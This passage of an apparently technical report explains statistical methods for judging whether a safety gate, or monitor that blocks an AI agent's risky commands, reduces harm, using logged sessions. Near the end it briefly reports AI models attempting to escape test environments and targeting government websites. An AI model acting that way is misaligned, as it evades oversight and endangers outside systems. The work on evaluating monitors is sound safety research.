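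The reason it works takes a few lines of algebra. Fix a situation and leave *s* out of the notation, and let *h(a)* and *b(a)* be the true chance of harm and the true propensity. The expected value of the estimate is

Σ *π(a)* × *ĥ(a)* + Σ *b(a)* × [*π(a)* / *b̂(a)*] × [*h(a)* − *ĥ(a)*].

Subtracting the true harm rate, Σ *π(a)* × *h(a)*, leaves the bias:

Σ *π(a)* × [*ĥ(a)* − *h(a)*] × [1 − *b(a)* / *b̂(a)*].

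The first bracket is the error in the outcome model, and the second is the error in the propensity. If either is zero for an action, that action adds no bias. Farajtabar and colleagues prove this result for target policies that choose at random. When both errors are small, their product is much smaller. For example, a 10% relative error in each leaves a bias of about 1%.

The formula also covers a failure of support, where the logging policy never took an action. In that case *b(a)* is zero, the second bracket is 1, and the whole error of the outcome model remains, so the estimate for that action is no better than a guess.

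#### One part wrong, and both parts wrong

In the earlier example of 1,000 logged deletions, 800 direct deletions led to 40 harms and 200 deletions with a backup led to 2. The careful version's true harm rate is 1.4%. If the outcome model correctly predicts 5% harm for direct deletions but predicts 0% for deletions with a backup, the direct method gives 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0% = 0.5%, which makes the careful version look almost three times as safe as it is.

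With the correct weights of 0.125 and 4.5, the correction is

[0.125 × (40 − 40) + 4.5 × (2 − 0)] / 1,000 = 0.9%.

The model predicted 40 harms after direct deletions, and 40 occurred, so those records don't change the estimate. It predicted none after backups, but 2 occurred, which adds 0.9 percentage points and brings the estimate to 1.4%.

Now suppose the propensities are also wrong. The analyst takes them from the settings of a different version of the agent, and so believes the agent backs up 40% of the time when the true figure is 20%. The weight on backups falls from 4.5 to 2.25, the correction falls to 0.45 points and the estimate is 0.95%. The bias formula gives the same shortfall: 0.9 × (0% − 1%) × (1 − 0.2/0.4) = −0.45 points.

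| Outcome model | Assumed chance of a backup | Model alone | Weights alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40% (wrong) | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Wrong | 20% (right) | 0.5% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Wrong | 40% (wrong) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.95% |
| Wrong | 5% (wrong) | 0.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The last two rows show that the combined estimate can be less accurate than one of the methods alone, even though it has two chances to be right. With an assumed backup rate of 40%, the weights alone come closer to the truth. With an assumed rate of 5%, each backup gets a weight of 18, and the combined estimate is off by 2.7 points, while the bad outcome model alone is off by only 0.9. Underestimating how common an action is can therefore make the estimate worse than using no weights at all.

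### Doubly robust estimates over a session

Jiang and Li extended the estimator to sessions by treating each step as a separate decision whose outcome is everything that follows. The analyst starts at the end of a logged session with *D_{T+1}* = 0 and works backwards:

*D_t* = *V̂(s_t)* + *ρ_t* × [*H_t* + *D_{t+1}* − *Q̂(s_t, a_t)*].

Here *Q̂* might come from fitted Q evaluation, *V̂(s_t)* is the average of *Q̂* over the target policy's actions, and *ρ_t* is the one-step ratio from the previous section. The value at the first step, *D_1*, is the estimate from one session, and the analyst averages these estimates over all sessions. If *Q̂* is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to per-decision importance sampling.

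The analyst has to fit *Q̂* on different sessions from those in the average, because a model's predictions look too accurate on the outcomes used to fit it. To use the whole log, Jiang and Li split it in half, fit a model on each half, apply each model to the other half and average the results.

They tested the method on a version of the car-and-hill problem from the previous section, with 100 steps per session and 5,000 logged sessions. For all four target policies, the doubly robust estimate had a smaller error than weighting with the full log when the data was split suitably. In a sailing game, self-normalised weighting did as well as the doubly robust estimate for two of the four policies.

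The hill problem is a favourable test because the car responds to each action in a fully predictable way. Jiang and Li prove that a good outcome model removes only the variance from the logging policy's random choice of actions. Chance events in the environment, such as a server being busy or a user noticing a mistake, still add variance.

They also show that this remaining variance is unavoidable in some problems. If a situation is the full history of the session and the analyst assumes nothing else about the environment, no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than the doubly robust one with a perfect outcome model. This minimum variance still contains the squared products of ratios. An AI agent's transcript is such a history. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions of 50 steps with 90% agreement per step, if harm depends only on chance after the last action, even a perfect outcome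 model would give an estimate only as precise as one from about 52 sessions. The analyst can do better only by assuming that different transcripts are alike in the ways that matter.

Errors in the propensities also multiply. In the many-step bias formula of Farajtabar and colleagues, each step's product of errors is multiplied by the ratios of true to assumed propensity from all earlier steps. If every assumed propensity is 5% too low, those ratios multiply to about 13 after 50 steps. A company therefore needs accurate propensities to benefit from double robustness in long sessions, and language models do not always provide them.

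### A test on language models

Landesberg and Narayan compared all these approaches on language models in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Five policies answered every prompt. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. The others were a copy with a different random seed, the same model with a new system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version told to give confusing, low-quality answers.

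GPT-5 graded every answer, and the researchers treated its grades as the truth. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, served as the judge. Judges like this can have systematic biases, such as a preference for long answers, so the researchers calibrated its scores by using a sample of answers with GPT-5 grades to learn which grade to expect for each judge score.

They ran thirteen estimators with five sample sizes, five amounts of graded data and 50 random seeds. The table shows the share of policy pairs that each estimator ranked correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

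| Method | Needs new answers from the target policy | Pairs in the right order | With adjustment for answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised weights | No | 38.3% | 37.4% |
| Stabilised weights | No | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | Yes | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights | Yes | 90.9% | 94.1% |
| Blend of doubly robust estimators | Yes | 91.9% | 92.1% |
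| New answers, uncalibrated judge | Yes | 90.9% | not tested |
| New answers, calibrated judge | Yes | 91.8% | 94.4% |

The two methods that used only the log did worse than guessing. The best method generated new answers with each target policy and scored them with the calibrated judge. The doubly robust versions also needed those new answers, and adding the log did not improve the results. The weighted records mostly added noise, so the estimator relied on its outcome model.

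#### Why better weights did not help

Stabilising the weights means replacing them with smoother ones that rise or fall steadily with the judge's score. This raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80% for the three policies that differed from the logging policy, but the rankings stayed close to chance.

| Policy | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilised | Coverage | Inflation of the standard error |
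|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9 times |
| New system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5 times |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8 times |
| Unhelpful version | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6 times |

An effective sample size of 95.4% means the weights have a standard deviation of only about 0.22 around their average of 1. With weights this close to 1, the estimate stays near the plain average of the logged data, which is probably why the method barely distinguished the policies.

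Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower bound on the standard error of any weighted estimate:

standard error ≥ *σ* × (*α* / √(*β* × *n*)) × √(1 + *χ²*).

The bound concerns a region of answers typical of the target policy, which the researchers define to contain 90% of that policy's own answers (*α* = 0.9). Coverage, *β*, is the share of logged answers that fall in this region. The noise in the outcomes there is at least *σ*, and *χ²* measures how differently the two policies distribute their answers within the region. Smoothing the weights cannot bring an accurate estimate below the bound. The researchers advise against relying on the log if coverage is under 70%, a threshold they set for detecting a difference of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 with about 5,000 prompts.

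However, coverage seems to account for only a small part of the inflation. For the new system prompt, *α*/√*β* is about 1.3, while the standard error grew by a factor of 60.5. If the reported inflation is the product of the two factors in the bound, most of it comes from the mismatch inside the region. The larger model had much lower coverage but less inflation, which fits this explanation. An analyst who checks only coverage could therefore miss the mismatch.

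The propensities were also unreliable. The copy was identical to the logging policy, so its weights should all have been 1 and its effective sample size should have been 100%, but its effective sample size was 26.2%. The researchers had computed each answer's probability afterwards by running the text through the model again. They suspect the mismatch came from differences in how the text was split into tokens and small numerical differences between runs. They could not separate this problem from poor coverage, so the experiment doesn't show how well weighting would work with exact propensities.

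#### Where the log may still be enough

Landesberg and Narayan make an exception for short outputs, nearly identical policies and choices between tools. Coverage shrinks exponentially as an answer gets longer, because the number of possible texts grows with every token. But if an agent chooses among only five tools, a log can easily contain many examples of each. The company's choice between deleting directly and backing up first also has only two options. However, Landesberg and Narayan offer the exception only as a possibility, and their benchmark contained no tool choices.

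For open-ended behaviour, the paper recommends collecting new answers and scoring them with a calibrated judge, after checking that the calibration holds for the policy being evaluated. The calibration failed for the unhelpful version, whose answers the judge overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper suggests grading 50 to 200 answers per policy for this check, which is reasonable for average quality but far too few for rare harm. If harm occurs in 0.2% of sessions, 200 graded sessions would contain 0.4 harms on average.

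New answers are also harder to get from an agent than from a chatbot. A chatbot can answer an old prompt again without affecting anyone, and "What happens in a session after a block" describes how developers regenerate replies from real conversations. An agent's commands change files and send messages, so a new session needs either the real environment or a substitute for it.

### A learned environment for agents

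Liu and colleagues built such a substitute from logs. Their world model, a learned simulator of the environment, turns each text the agent receives into a list of 64 numbers. A diffusion model, which generates data by starting from random noise and removing it in stages, then produces the list for the next response. An adapter converts that list into a form the agent can read, and the agent chooses an action. This repeats for up to 30 steps. The system predicts a score for each simulated session and averages the scores.

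The researchers trained a separate world model on each of several logs, which had 256 to 744 sessions each. The agents in these logs succeeded in only 3.5% to 12.5% of sessions. None of the logs came from the agent under evaluation. The tests covered four benchmarks: answering questions by searching (HotpotQA), science experiments in a text game (ScienceWorld), household tasks in text (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

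For each evaluated agent, they created five versions that took 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their actions at random. They ran every version in the real benchmark and compared the true ranking with the predicted one. The table gives the average rank correlation over six comparisons, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means there is no relationship between them.

| Method | Average rank correlation |
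|---|---|
| Diffusion world model | 0.82 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.48 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 |
| Direct method | −0.07 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 |

The weights were extreme, with session ratios spanning 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. One doubly robust estimate had a magnitude of about 6 × 10²⁰, for a score that can't exceed 1. The test of fitted Q evaluation wasn't fair. The agents didn't provide probabilities for every possible action, so the researchers assumed that the agent would take whichever action scored highest in the fitted model, which meant they were evaluating a different agent. In an earlier benchmark cited in *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation* (2021), fitted Q evaluation outperformed the other methods.

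The ranking task was also easy in one respect, because an agent that acts more randomly usually does worse. Using the true scores that Liu and colleagues report, a rule that ranks the five versions by their share of random actions gets an average correlation of about 0.93 on the five comparisons that involve a single agent. The world model averages 0.82 on the same five. It gets 0.81 on the sixth comparison, which mixed versions of two agents, but most of the differences there also came from random actions. The results are therefore little evidence of whether the method could tell an agent from a slightly more cautious version of itself.

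Most comparisons include only five versions, so the uncertainty is large. In one ALFWorld comparison, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1.00. In the other, the correlation ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 across individual random seeds.

The predicted scores were far too high. They ranged from 0.36 to 0.79, while the true scores ranged from 0 to 0.25. In ALFWorld, one fully random agent succeeded in none of its 72 real sessions, but the world model gave it a score of 0.778. This may be partly because the researchers repeated successful sessions five times in the training data to make up for their rarity. A company that did the same with harmful sessions might get a simulator that exaggerates harm. If approval depended on a fixed limit on the harm rate, errors of this size would make the decision meaningless.

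The method also steers the simulated environment towards responses that suit the evaluated agent's later actions. A real server responds to a given command in the same way whichever agent sent it. The steering arises because the exact correction divides by the logging agent's action probabilities, which Liu and colleagues treat as unknown and leave out. They state that a perfect model of the log would still reproduce the evaluated agent's true sessions. However, their derivation drops the logging agent's probabilities from an integral, and the claim holds only if the product of those probabilities is the same for every session. In a safety evaluation, the steering could remove the unfamiliar situations in which an agent is most likely to cause harm.

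The company also couldn't easily detect a bad simulator from its log. Liu and colleagues found that world models that better predicted held-out records did not consistently evaluate agents more accurately. They suggest using the simulator only to rank candidates, then testing the best ones, or those hardest to tell apart, in a small number of real sessions.

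## When the log holds no example of the cautious action

Reweighting can't add actions that the log doesn't contain. The company's log contains no refusals, and refusals are exactly what a gate adds.

A log can also lack examples of the less cautious action. If a gate refuses every command that a monitor scores above 0.94, its log has no record of what those commands would have done. Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, observes that support often fails in real systems because logging policies contain hard eligibility rules or safety constraints, such as clinical guidelines that rule out a treatment for certain patients. Safety rules usually apply without exception, so the log lacks the cases an analyst would need to compare refusing an action with allowing it.

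### Untried actions count as harmless

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, work out what importance sampling does when actions are missing. The propensities cancel as before, but only for the actions that the log contains. With *π(a)* as the target policy's probability of action *a* and *h(a)* as the average harm that follows it, the expected value of the weighted average is

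Σ_tried *π(a)* × *h(a)*.

The true harm rate is the sum over all actions, tried and untried. Subtracting it leaves

bias = −Σ_untried *π(a)* × *h(a)*.

Importance sampling in effect gives each untried action an outcome of zero, so its estimate of harm is too low by exactly the harm that follows those actions.

Whether scoring an untried action as zero is a cautious mistake depends on the outcome being measured. In a recommender system, the reward might be a click or a purchase, so zero is the worst result and an untried action looks bad. When the outcome is harm, zero is the best result, so an untried action looks perfectly safe. In one experiment, Sachdeva and colleagues shifted all the rewards from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0. The shift doesn't change which actions are better, but it made the policies that importance sampling selected much worse.

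In the running example, the gate would have fired in 3,000 sessions, of which 160 went on to end in harm. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the other 40 harms all fell in the 97,000 sessions in which the gate would never have fired. The gated and ungated agents do the same thing in those sessions, so each has a weight of 1. In the other 3,000, the logged agent ran a command that the gate would have refused, so each has a weight of 0. The estimated harm rate is

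(40 × 1 + 160 × 0) / 100,000 = 0.04%.

If *q* is the harm rate in the 3,000 sessions after a block, the true overall rate is 0.04% + 3% × *q*. The estimate is right only if *q* is zero, meaning no harm follows a block. That is a reasonable assumption for a stop-only gate, because a block ends the session (see "The part of a gate's effect that logs do show"). After a deny-and-continue gate blocks a command, the agent might delete the same files with a different one.

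The company can detect the gap by using the same weights to estimate the share of harmless sessions. This comes to 96,960 / 100,000, or 96.96%. Adding the harm rate of 0.04% gives 97%, when the total should be 100%. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected average weight plus the target policy's probability of taking an untried action equals 1. An average weight of 0.97 therefore points to a gap of 3%. The check is less reliable for long sessions, where a few very large weights can dominate the average and a shortfall may be due to chance.

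Self-normalised weighting hides the gap by dividing by the sum of the weights, which gives a harmful share of 40 / 97,000, or 0.041%, and a harmless share of 99.959%. The two figures now add up to 100% only because the method assumes that sessions that trigger the gate would be as safe as those that don't.

A company that compares several gates by importance sampling will tend to favour the ones that fire most. Suppose a gate refuses the first command of every session and never fires again. The gate is useless, because an agent that repeats its command would cause as much harm as before. But every logged session has a weight of zero, so the estimated harm rate is 0%.

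A larger log doesn't remove the bias. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, restated here in terms of harm, one policy has a true harm rate of 10% and another has a rate of 70%. If the worse policy takes untried actions at least 60% of the time, importance sampling may select it even with infinite data, because up to 60 percentage points of its harm go uncounted. For the company, ten times as many ungated sessions would narrow the 95% confidence interval around its estimate from about 0.029–0.054% to 0.036–0.044%, but the company would still learn nothing about *q*.

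### The outcome model can only guess

For untried actions, a doubly robust estimator has no logged outcomes with which to correct its outcome model. In the running example, the estimate becomes

0.04% + 3% × *q̂*,

where *q̂* is the predicted harm rate after a block.

We can't tell a good *q̂* from a bad one using the log. Suppose the model has an input that marks whether the gate refused the command. This input is "no" at every logged step, so a regression that penalises large coefficients will give it no effect. The model then predicts that a session continues after a refusal just as it did without one, with harm in 160 of 3,000 cases, or 5.3%. The estimated harm rate with the gate is therefore 0.2%, the same as without it.

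Another model could fit the log equally well but treat a refused command as a step on which nothing ran. If harm is rare after such steps in the log, this model would predict a *q̂* near zero, and the gate would seem to prevent four fifths of all harm.

The table shows what each estimate assumes about the 3,000 sessions. The 5.3% in the third row is the gate's break-even rate, at which it neither adds nor removes harm.

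| Estimate | Assumed harm rate after a block | Harm rate with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0% | 0.04% |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.041% | 0.041% |
| Outcome model that ignores refusals | 5.3% | 0.20% |
| Worst case | 100% | 3.04% |

Extrapolating with an outcome model can work if the model is good. Sachdeva and colleagues used logs with missing actions to choose policies for classifying images and handling credit-card data, and the doubly robust method, which uses such a model, was among the best. It did substantially worse when they withheld some input features from the outcome model, and they note that the method has no protection against this kind of error.

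### Considering only policies close to the log

Another remedy is to avoid policies that the log can't evaluate. The strictest version removes every untried action from the target policy and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This doesn't help with a gate, because the untried action is the refusal, and removing it leaves the ungated agent.

Sachdeva and colleagues prefer to cap how often the target policy may take untried actions. The cap limits the error without any assumption about outcomes, since harm is at most 1 per session. To keep the error to at most 0.1 percentage points, half its current harm rate, the company can consider only gates that fire in at most 100 of the 100,000 sessions. The gate it wants fires 30 times as often. A gate within the cap could prevent at most 100 of the 200 harms, even if every refusal were correct.

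This approach did well in Sachdeva and colleagues' experiments, and they recommend it for practical use. However, they were trying to find a good policy among many. A company considering one particular gate would learn only that the gate is too different from the current agent to evaluate.

### Worst-case bounds

An analyst can also report a range. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split a policy's average outcome into a part that the log can estimate and a part that it can't. They estimate the first part in the usual way and put limits on the second. The simplest limits, which follow work by the economist Charles Manski, use only the lowest and highest possible outcomes. In the running example, *q* must lie between 0% and 100%, so the gated agent's harm rate lies between

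0.04% + 3% × 0 = 0.04% and 0.04% + 3% × 1 = 3.04%.

The width of this range is the share of sessions in which the gate fires. A larger log would give a more precise estimate of that share but wouldn't narrow the range.

The calculation leaves out sampling error, which matters in small logs. Khan and colleagues simulated decisions using a standard dataset on yeast proteins. The worst-case range contained the true value, or came within 0.01 of it, 75% of the time with 1,000 records and 99.2% of the time with 10,000. If the company allows for sampling error, its range becomes roughly 0.03% to 3.15%.

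Worst-case bounds can almost never show that a gate reduces harm. The harm rate without the gate is 0.04% + 3% × 5.3%. The upper bound with the gate is 0.04% + 3% × 100%, because it assumes that every session in which the gate fires ends in harm. The upper bound is higher than the ungated rate for any gate, unless every session in which the gate fires would have ended in harm without it. The bounds can still show that a gate which rarely fires can't add much harm. A gate that fires in 10 of 100,000 sessions can raise the harm rate by at most 0.01 percentage points.

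### Tighter bounds from smoothness

Khan and colleagues obtain narrower bounds by assuming that similar situations have similar outcomes. Let *h(x)* be the average harm after a refusal in situation *x*, and let *d(x, x′)* be the distance between two situations. Their assumption, known as Lipschitz smoothness, is

|*h(x)* − *h(x′)*| ≤ *L* × *d(x, x′)*,

where *L* limits how quickly the harm rate can change. If the log has no refusal in situation *x*, each situation *x′* in which it does have refusals still puts limits on *h(x)*. The tightest of these are

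max over *x′* of [*ĥ(x′)* − *L* × *d(x, x′)*] ≤ *h(x)* ≤ min over *x′* of [*ĥ(x′)* + *L* × *d(x, x′)*],

where *ĥ* is the harm rate fitted to the logged refusals. The analyst also keeps both limits between 0 and 1. Khan and colleagues prove that, in large samples, no method can give narrower bounds under the same assumption.

The bounds need at least some refusals to extrapolate from. The company's log has none, so assuming smoothness does not narrow the range for its first gate, which remains 0.04% to 3.04%.

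The smoothness assumption becomes useful once a gate is running. Suppose the company's gate refuses commands with a monitor score above 0.94, and the company wants to lower the threshold to 0.90. The log has refusals only above 0.94. Suppose harm followed 2% of the refusals just above that score. If *L* is 1, the harm rate after refusal can change by at most one percentage point for every 0.01 of score, so at a score of 0.92 it is between 0% and 4%. If the newly refused commands have scores spread evenly from 0.90 to 0.94, their average upper bound is also 4%, compared with 100% without the smoothness assumption.

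#### Choosing how much smoothness to assume

The fastest change in the harm rate among situations that do have refusals gives only a minimum for *L*, because the rate may change faster where there are none. Khan and colleagues therefore advise against committing to one value of *L*. They suggest starting from the requirement the policy must meet and working out how much smoothness would guarantee it.

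For example, if the company can accept harm after at most 5% of the new refusals, then 2% + 0.02 × *L* must be at most 5%, so *L* can be at most 1.5. Someone who knows the agent well then has to judge whether the harm rate could change by more than 1.5 percentage points per 0.01 of score.

Khan and colleagues tested the method on visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site chose its featured article at random. They kept only the data that would have come from a policy of withholding certain articles from visitors who seemed unlikely to click, then estimated click rates for less restrictive policies. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of visits lacked support, depending on the policy. With *L* = 1, the ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case ranges, and the improvement was greatest where the fewest visits lacked support.

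The researchers also checked their results against the random data. An outcome model on its own overestimated the click rates, while the ranges with larger values of *L* consistently overlapped the confidence intervals from the random data. This is encouraging, but five numbers described each visitor, and an AI agent's transcript is far more complicated. Khan and colleagues warn that when situations have many dimensions, most situations are far apart and the bounds become loose. Using a single monitor score avoids this but makes smoothness harder to defend. For example, if the monitor gives every database deletion a score of at least 0.94, the kind of command changes abruptly at that score, and the harm rate may too.

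Assuming that harm changes in only one direction as the score rises can help more than assuming smoothness. Khan and colleagues give the example of a medical risk score, where a higher score might never mean a better average outcome. If harm after a refusal never falls as the monitor's score rises, then the 2% rate just above 0.94 is an upper bound for all lower scores. This assumption seems plausible but could be wrong, because lower-scoring commands may more often belong to legitimate tasks that the agent keeps trying to finish by other means.

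### Changing a rule only when the worst case is no worse

In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) use bounds of this kind to choose a new policy. They study a risk assessment that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, use when deciding whether to release arrested people before trial. One part adds up points for factors such as age and previous convictions, and flags anyone who scores 4 or more as at elevated risk of committing a new violent crime.

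The data came from an experiment with 1,891 cases, and a new violent crime followed in 109 of them. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the assessment, but not the flag itself. Everyone with 5 points was flagged and nobody with 2 points was. Any other threshold would have flagged some people differently, and the data held no examples of that.

For each alternative rule, the method uses the recorded outcomes wherever that rule agrees with the existing one. Wherever they disagree, it uses the worst outcome that the data and assumptions allow. It then selects the rule with the best worst case:

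chosen rule = the rule that maximises [the minimum of *V*(rule, *m*) over all allowed outcome models *m*],

where *V* is the average benefit minus costs. The existing rule involves no disagreement, so its value needs no extrapolation and it is always available as a fallback. The method departs from it only where the worst case is no worse. If the assumptions are correct, the chosen rule is therefore at least as good on average. With limited data, this guarantee holds with a chosen probability and up to an error that shrinks as the sample grows.

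#### What the method recommended

Ben-Michael and colleagues first changed only the threshold for the flag. They counted each flag as a harm, since it could lead to detention, and varied how much weight they gave to a violent crime. They also assumed that the effects of flagging and of not flagging changed smoothly with the number of points, and used a confidence level of 80%.

| Cost of a violent crime | Recommended threshold | Change in flags |
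|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 times the cost of a flag | 6 points | 95% fewer |
| At least 11 times the cost of a flag | 4 points | None |

Removing a flag has a guaranteed benefit, and the method removes flags when that benefit outweighs the worst increase in crime that the assumptions allow. Its more lenient threshold therefore doesn't mean that fewer flags would reduce violent crime. On this evidence, anyone who thinks a violent crime is much more than 11 times as bad as a flag should keep the existing threshold.

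The smoothness assumption also made it easier to recommend leniency than strictness. The estimated effect of not flagging someone barely varied with the number of points, so the researchers allowed it to change by at most 0.047 per point. This gave useful bounds on what would happen if people with 4 or 5 points went unflagged. The estimated effect of flagging someone jumped between 5 and 6 points, so they allowed it to change by up to 1.3 per point. That limit was so loose that the data provided essentially no information about flagging people with fewer than 4 points.

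The method changed less in other parts of the assessment. When the researchers let it alter the points for each risk factor, it kept the existing rule once a violent crime cost at least five times as much as a flag. When they attached the cost to the judge's decision to require cash bail instead of to the flag, no change remained after they allowed for sampling error. The effects of the table that recommends whether to require cash bail were small and uncertain, so the method left the table unchanged except in the extreme case where a violent crime costs no more than recommending bail.

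A rule that is safe on average can still make some groups worse off. *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) therefore limits the average risk of worse outcomes across subgroups. The researchers studied a US military system that rated the security of regions during the Vietnam War and helped commanders choose targets for air strikes. This system also followed a fixed rule, so they had to extrapolate, using a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution over possible effects that the analyst chooses before seeing the data. Their revised rule rated most regions as more secure than the original had. A prior allows bolder conclusions than a worst-case bound, but those conclusions depend heavily on the prior where the log has no examples.

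Ben-Michael and colleagues define safety relative to the existing rule, which for a company considering its first gate is the ungated agent. Without further assumptions, the worst case after any refusal is certain harm, so their method would keep the agent ungated, even though that is the less cautious rule.

### Tightening a gate and loosening one

A tighter gate refuses actions that previously went ahead, and a looser one allows actions that were previously refused. The log is missing different information in each case.

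| Change | What the log shows | What the log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening | What happened when the command ran | What the agent would do after a refusal |
| Loosening | What the agent did after a refusal | What the command would have done |

Importance sampling underestimates harm whether the company is adding the gate or removing it. Suppose the company had used its gate from the start and was now thinking of removing it. Sessions with a refusal would have a weight of zero, because an ungated agent never receives one. The rest would have a weight of 1, and the estimated harm rate without the gate would be 0.04%. The true rate in the running example is 0.2%, five times as high. The method would therefore make adding the gate and removing it look equally safe.

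The assumption about direction also helps less when the company loosens the threshold. If executed commands become more harmful as their monitor scores rise, the harm rate just below the old threshold is a minimum for the newly allowed commands, but the company needs a maximum.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a gate that produces this kind of log. A classifier looks for a model's attempts to escape its test environment. When it flags one, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The log contains the attempt but not what would have happened if the action had run. A reviewer can judge how dangerous the attempt looks, but that judgement is a prediction, much like an outcome model's output.

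In October 2026, Anthropic took the broader step of suspending live internet access in its internal evaluations. KPRC AM 950's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had behaved dangerously, including by targeting government websites. A model with no connection can't reach an outside website, so the assumption of zero harm after the block is correct for this particular harm, but we know that from how networks work rather than from the log.

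Restoring access would be much harder to evaluate. Logs from evaluations without live access can't show how the models would use it. Logs from before the suspension record live access, but by older models.

Old logs are still worth keeping. Kato and Kaneko (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy*, combine data from periods with different policies, even when some actions have zero probability in some periods. A company could similarly combine its logs from before and after it installed a gate. The method assumes that situations and the outcomes of each action follow the same distributions in every period. That assumption would probably fail if the company replaced the model behind its agent, because what follows a command depends partly on what the agent does next.

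Tamano suggests looking further back within the same history. Two sessions may look alike after three steps, even if one then proposes a command that the gate allows and the other proposes one that it refuses. From the third step, both decisions have a positive probability, so the analyst can calculate weights there. This can't help with a system's first gate, because the log was recorded without a gate and refusals have zero probability from every earlier step too.

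For loosening, the method requires that the outcome model's error depend only on the earlier situation and the action, not on the current situation. This is doubtful for a gate, which refuses commands because they look more dangerous than the ones it allows. A model fitted to the allowed commands is therefore likely to underestimate the harm from the refused ones.

The missing examples are also easier to collect for tightening the gate than for loosening it. The company can learn what follows a refusal by refusing some commands in live sessions, where the main harm is lost work. But to learn what the refused commands would do, it has to run some that its gate flags as dangerous (see "Small experiments that fill the gap").

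## The part of a gate's effect that logs do show

A gated agent and an ungated one do the same things until the gate first blocks a command, because an allowed command has the same effect as one that no gate checked. The company can therefore count the harm before the first block directly in its ungated log, without weights or an outcome model. The log can't show how much harm the gated agent would cause after that block.

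### Splitting the harm rate at the first block

To find the first block in a logged session, the analyst runs the gate over the recorded steps in order and stops at the first action it refuses. *Interpretable Optimal Stopping* (2018) defines the stopping time of a rule on recorded data in the same way. For a gate, the definition is

*τ* = min {*t* : gate(record up to and including the action proposed at step *t*) = block}.

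If the gate allows every action, the session has no *τ*, and the gated and ungated versions are the same from beginning to end.

The part before *τ* needs no correction. The agent proposes each action with the same probability in both versions, and the gate lets it through, so the ratio at every step is exactly 1. The importance weight is the product of these ratios, so it is also 1, however long the session. The company can therefore use all 100,000 of its sessions at full weight.

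The gated agent's harmful sessions fall into two groups, depending on whether a block came before the first harm:

harm rate(gated) = *A* + *F* × *q*.

*A* is the share of sessions in which harm occurs with no block before it. *F* is the share in which the gate blocks something before any harm, and *q* is the share of those sessions that still end in harm. The previous section used this formula with *A* = 0.04% and *F* = 3%, which are correct for the company's log if the gate never fires too late.

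The same split works for the ungated agent:

harm rate(ungated) = *A* + *F* × *q*₀,

where *q*₀ is the harm rate after the same point when nothing stops the agent. In the log this is 160 out of 3,000, or 5.33%.

*A* is enough for some decisions. However well the agent responds to a block, the harm rate with the gate can't fall below 0.04%, so this gate can prevent at most 80% of the harm. A company that needs a harm rate of 0.02% can reject the gate without a live trial.

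Cryptographers use a similar argument to compare two versions of a system that behave identically unless some event occurs. The lecture slides of the cryptographer David Pointcheval give the inequality under the name of Shoup's lemma:

|Pr[A] − Pr[B]| ≤ Pr[event].

Here the event is a first block, so the gate can change the harm rate by at most 3 percentage points. The worst-case range from the previous section, 0.04% to 3.04%, is tighter because it also uses the harms in the log.

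### The break-even rate

*A* appears in both harm rates, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

harm rate(gated) − harm rate(ungated) = *F* × (*q* − *q*₀).

The gated agent is safer only if *q* is below *q*₀, the 5.33% harm rate that the same sessions had without the gate. That requires fewer than 160 of the 3,000 blocked sessions to end in harm.

| Harm rate after a block | Harms after a block | All harms per 100,000 sessions | Compared with no gate |
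|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 40 | 80% fewer |
| 2% | 60 | 100 | 50% fewer |
| 5.33% | 160 | 200 | No change |
| 10% | 300 | 340 | 70% more |

The company needs live sessions to find out which row applies (see "What happens in a session after a block"). The break-even rate is an estimate, with a 95% interval of about 4.6% to 6.2%, so even if a live test put *q* at 5%, the company couldn't be confident that the gate helps.

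The break-even rate also measures how selective the gate is. Of the 3,000 sessions it interrupts, 2,840 would have ended harmlessly. A second gate that interrupts only 400 sessions, 120 of which would have ended in harm, can prevent at most 120 harms instead of 160, but its break-even rate is 30%. If harm still followed 20% of its blocks, there would be 80 + 80 = 160 harms, compared with 200 without a gate. The first gate would increase total harm if harm followed more than about 5.3% of its blocks. A company that doesn't know how its agent handles refusals might reasonably prefer the more selective gate.

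Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derive a similar condition for task failure. Applied to harm, let *p* be the share of interrupted sessions that were heading for harm. Let *r* be the share of those that the interruption saves, and *d* the share of harmless sessions that it turns harmful. Interrupting helps when

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

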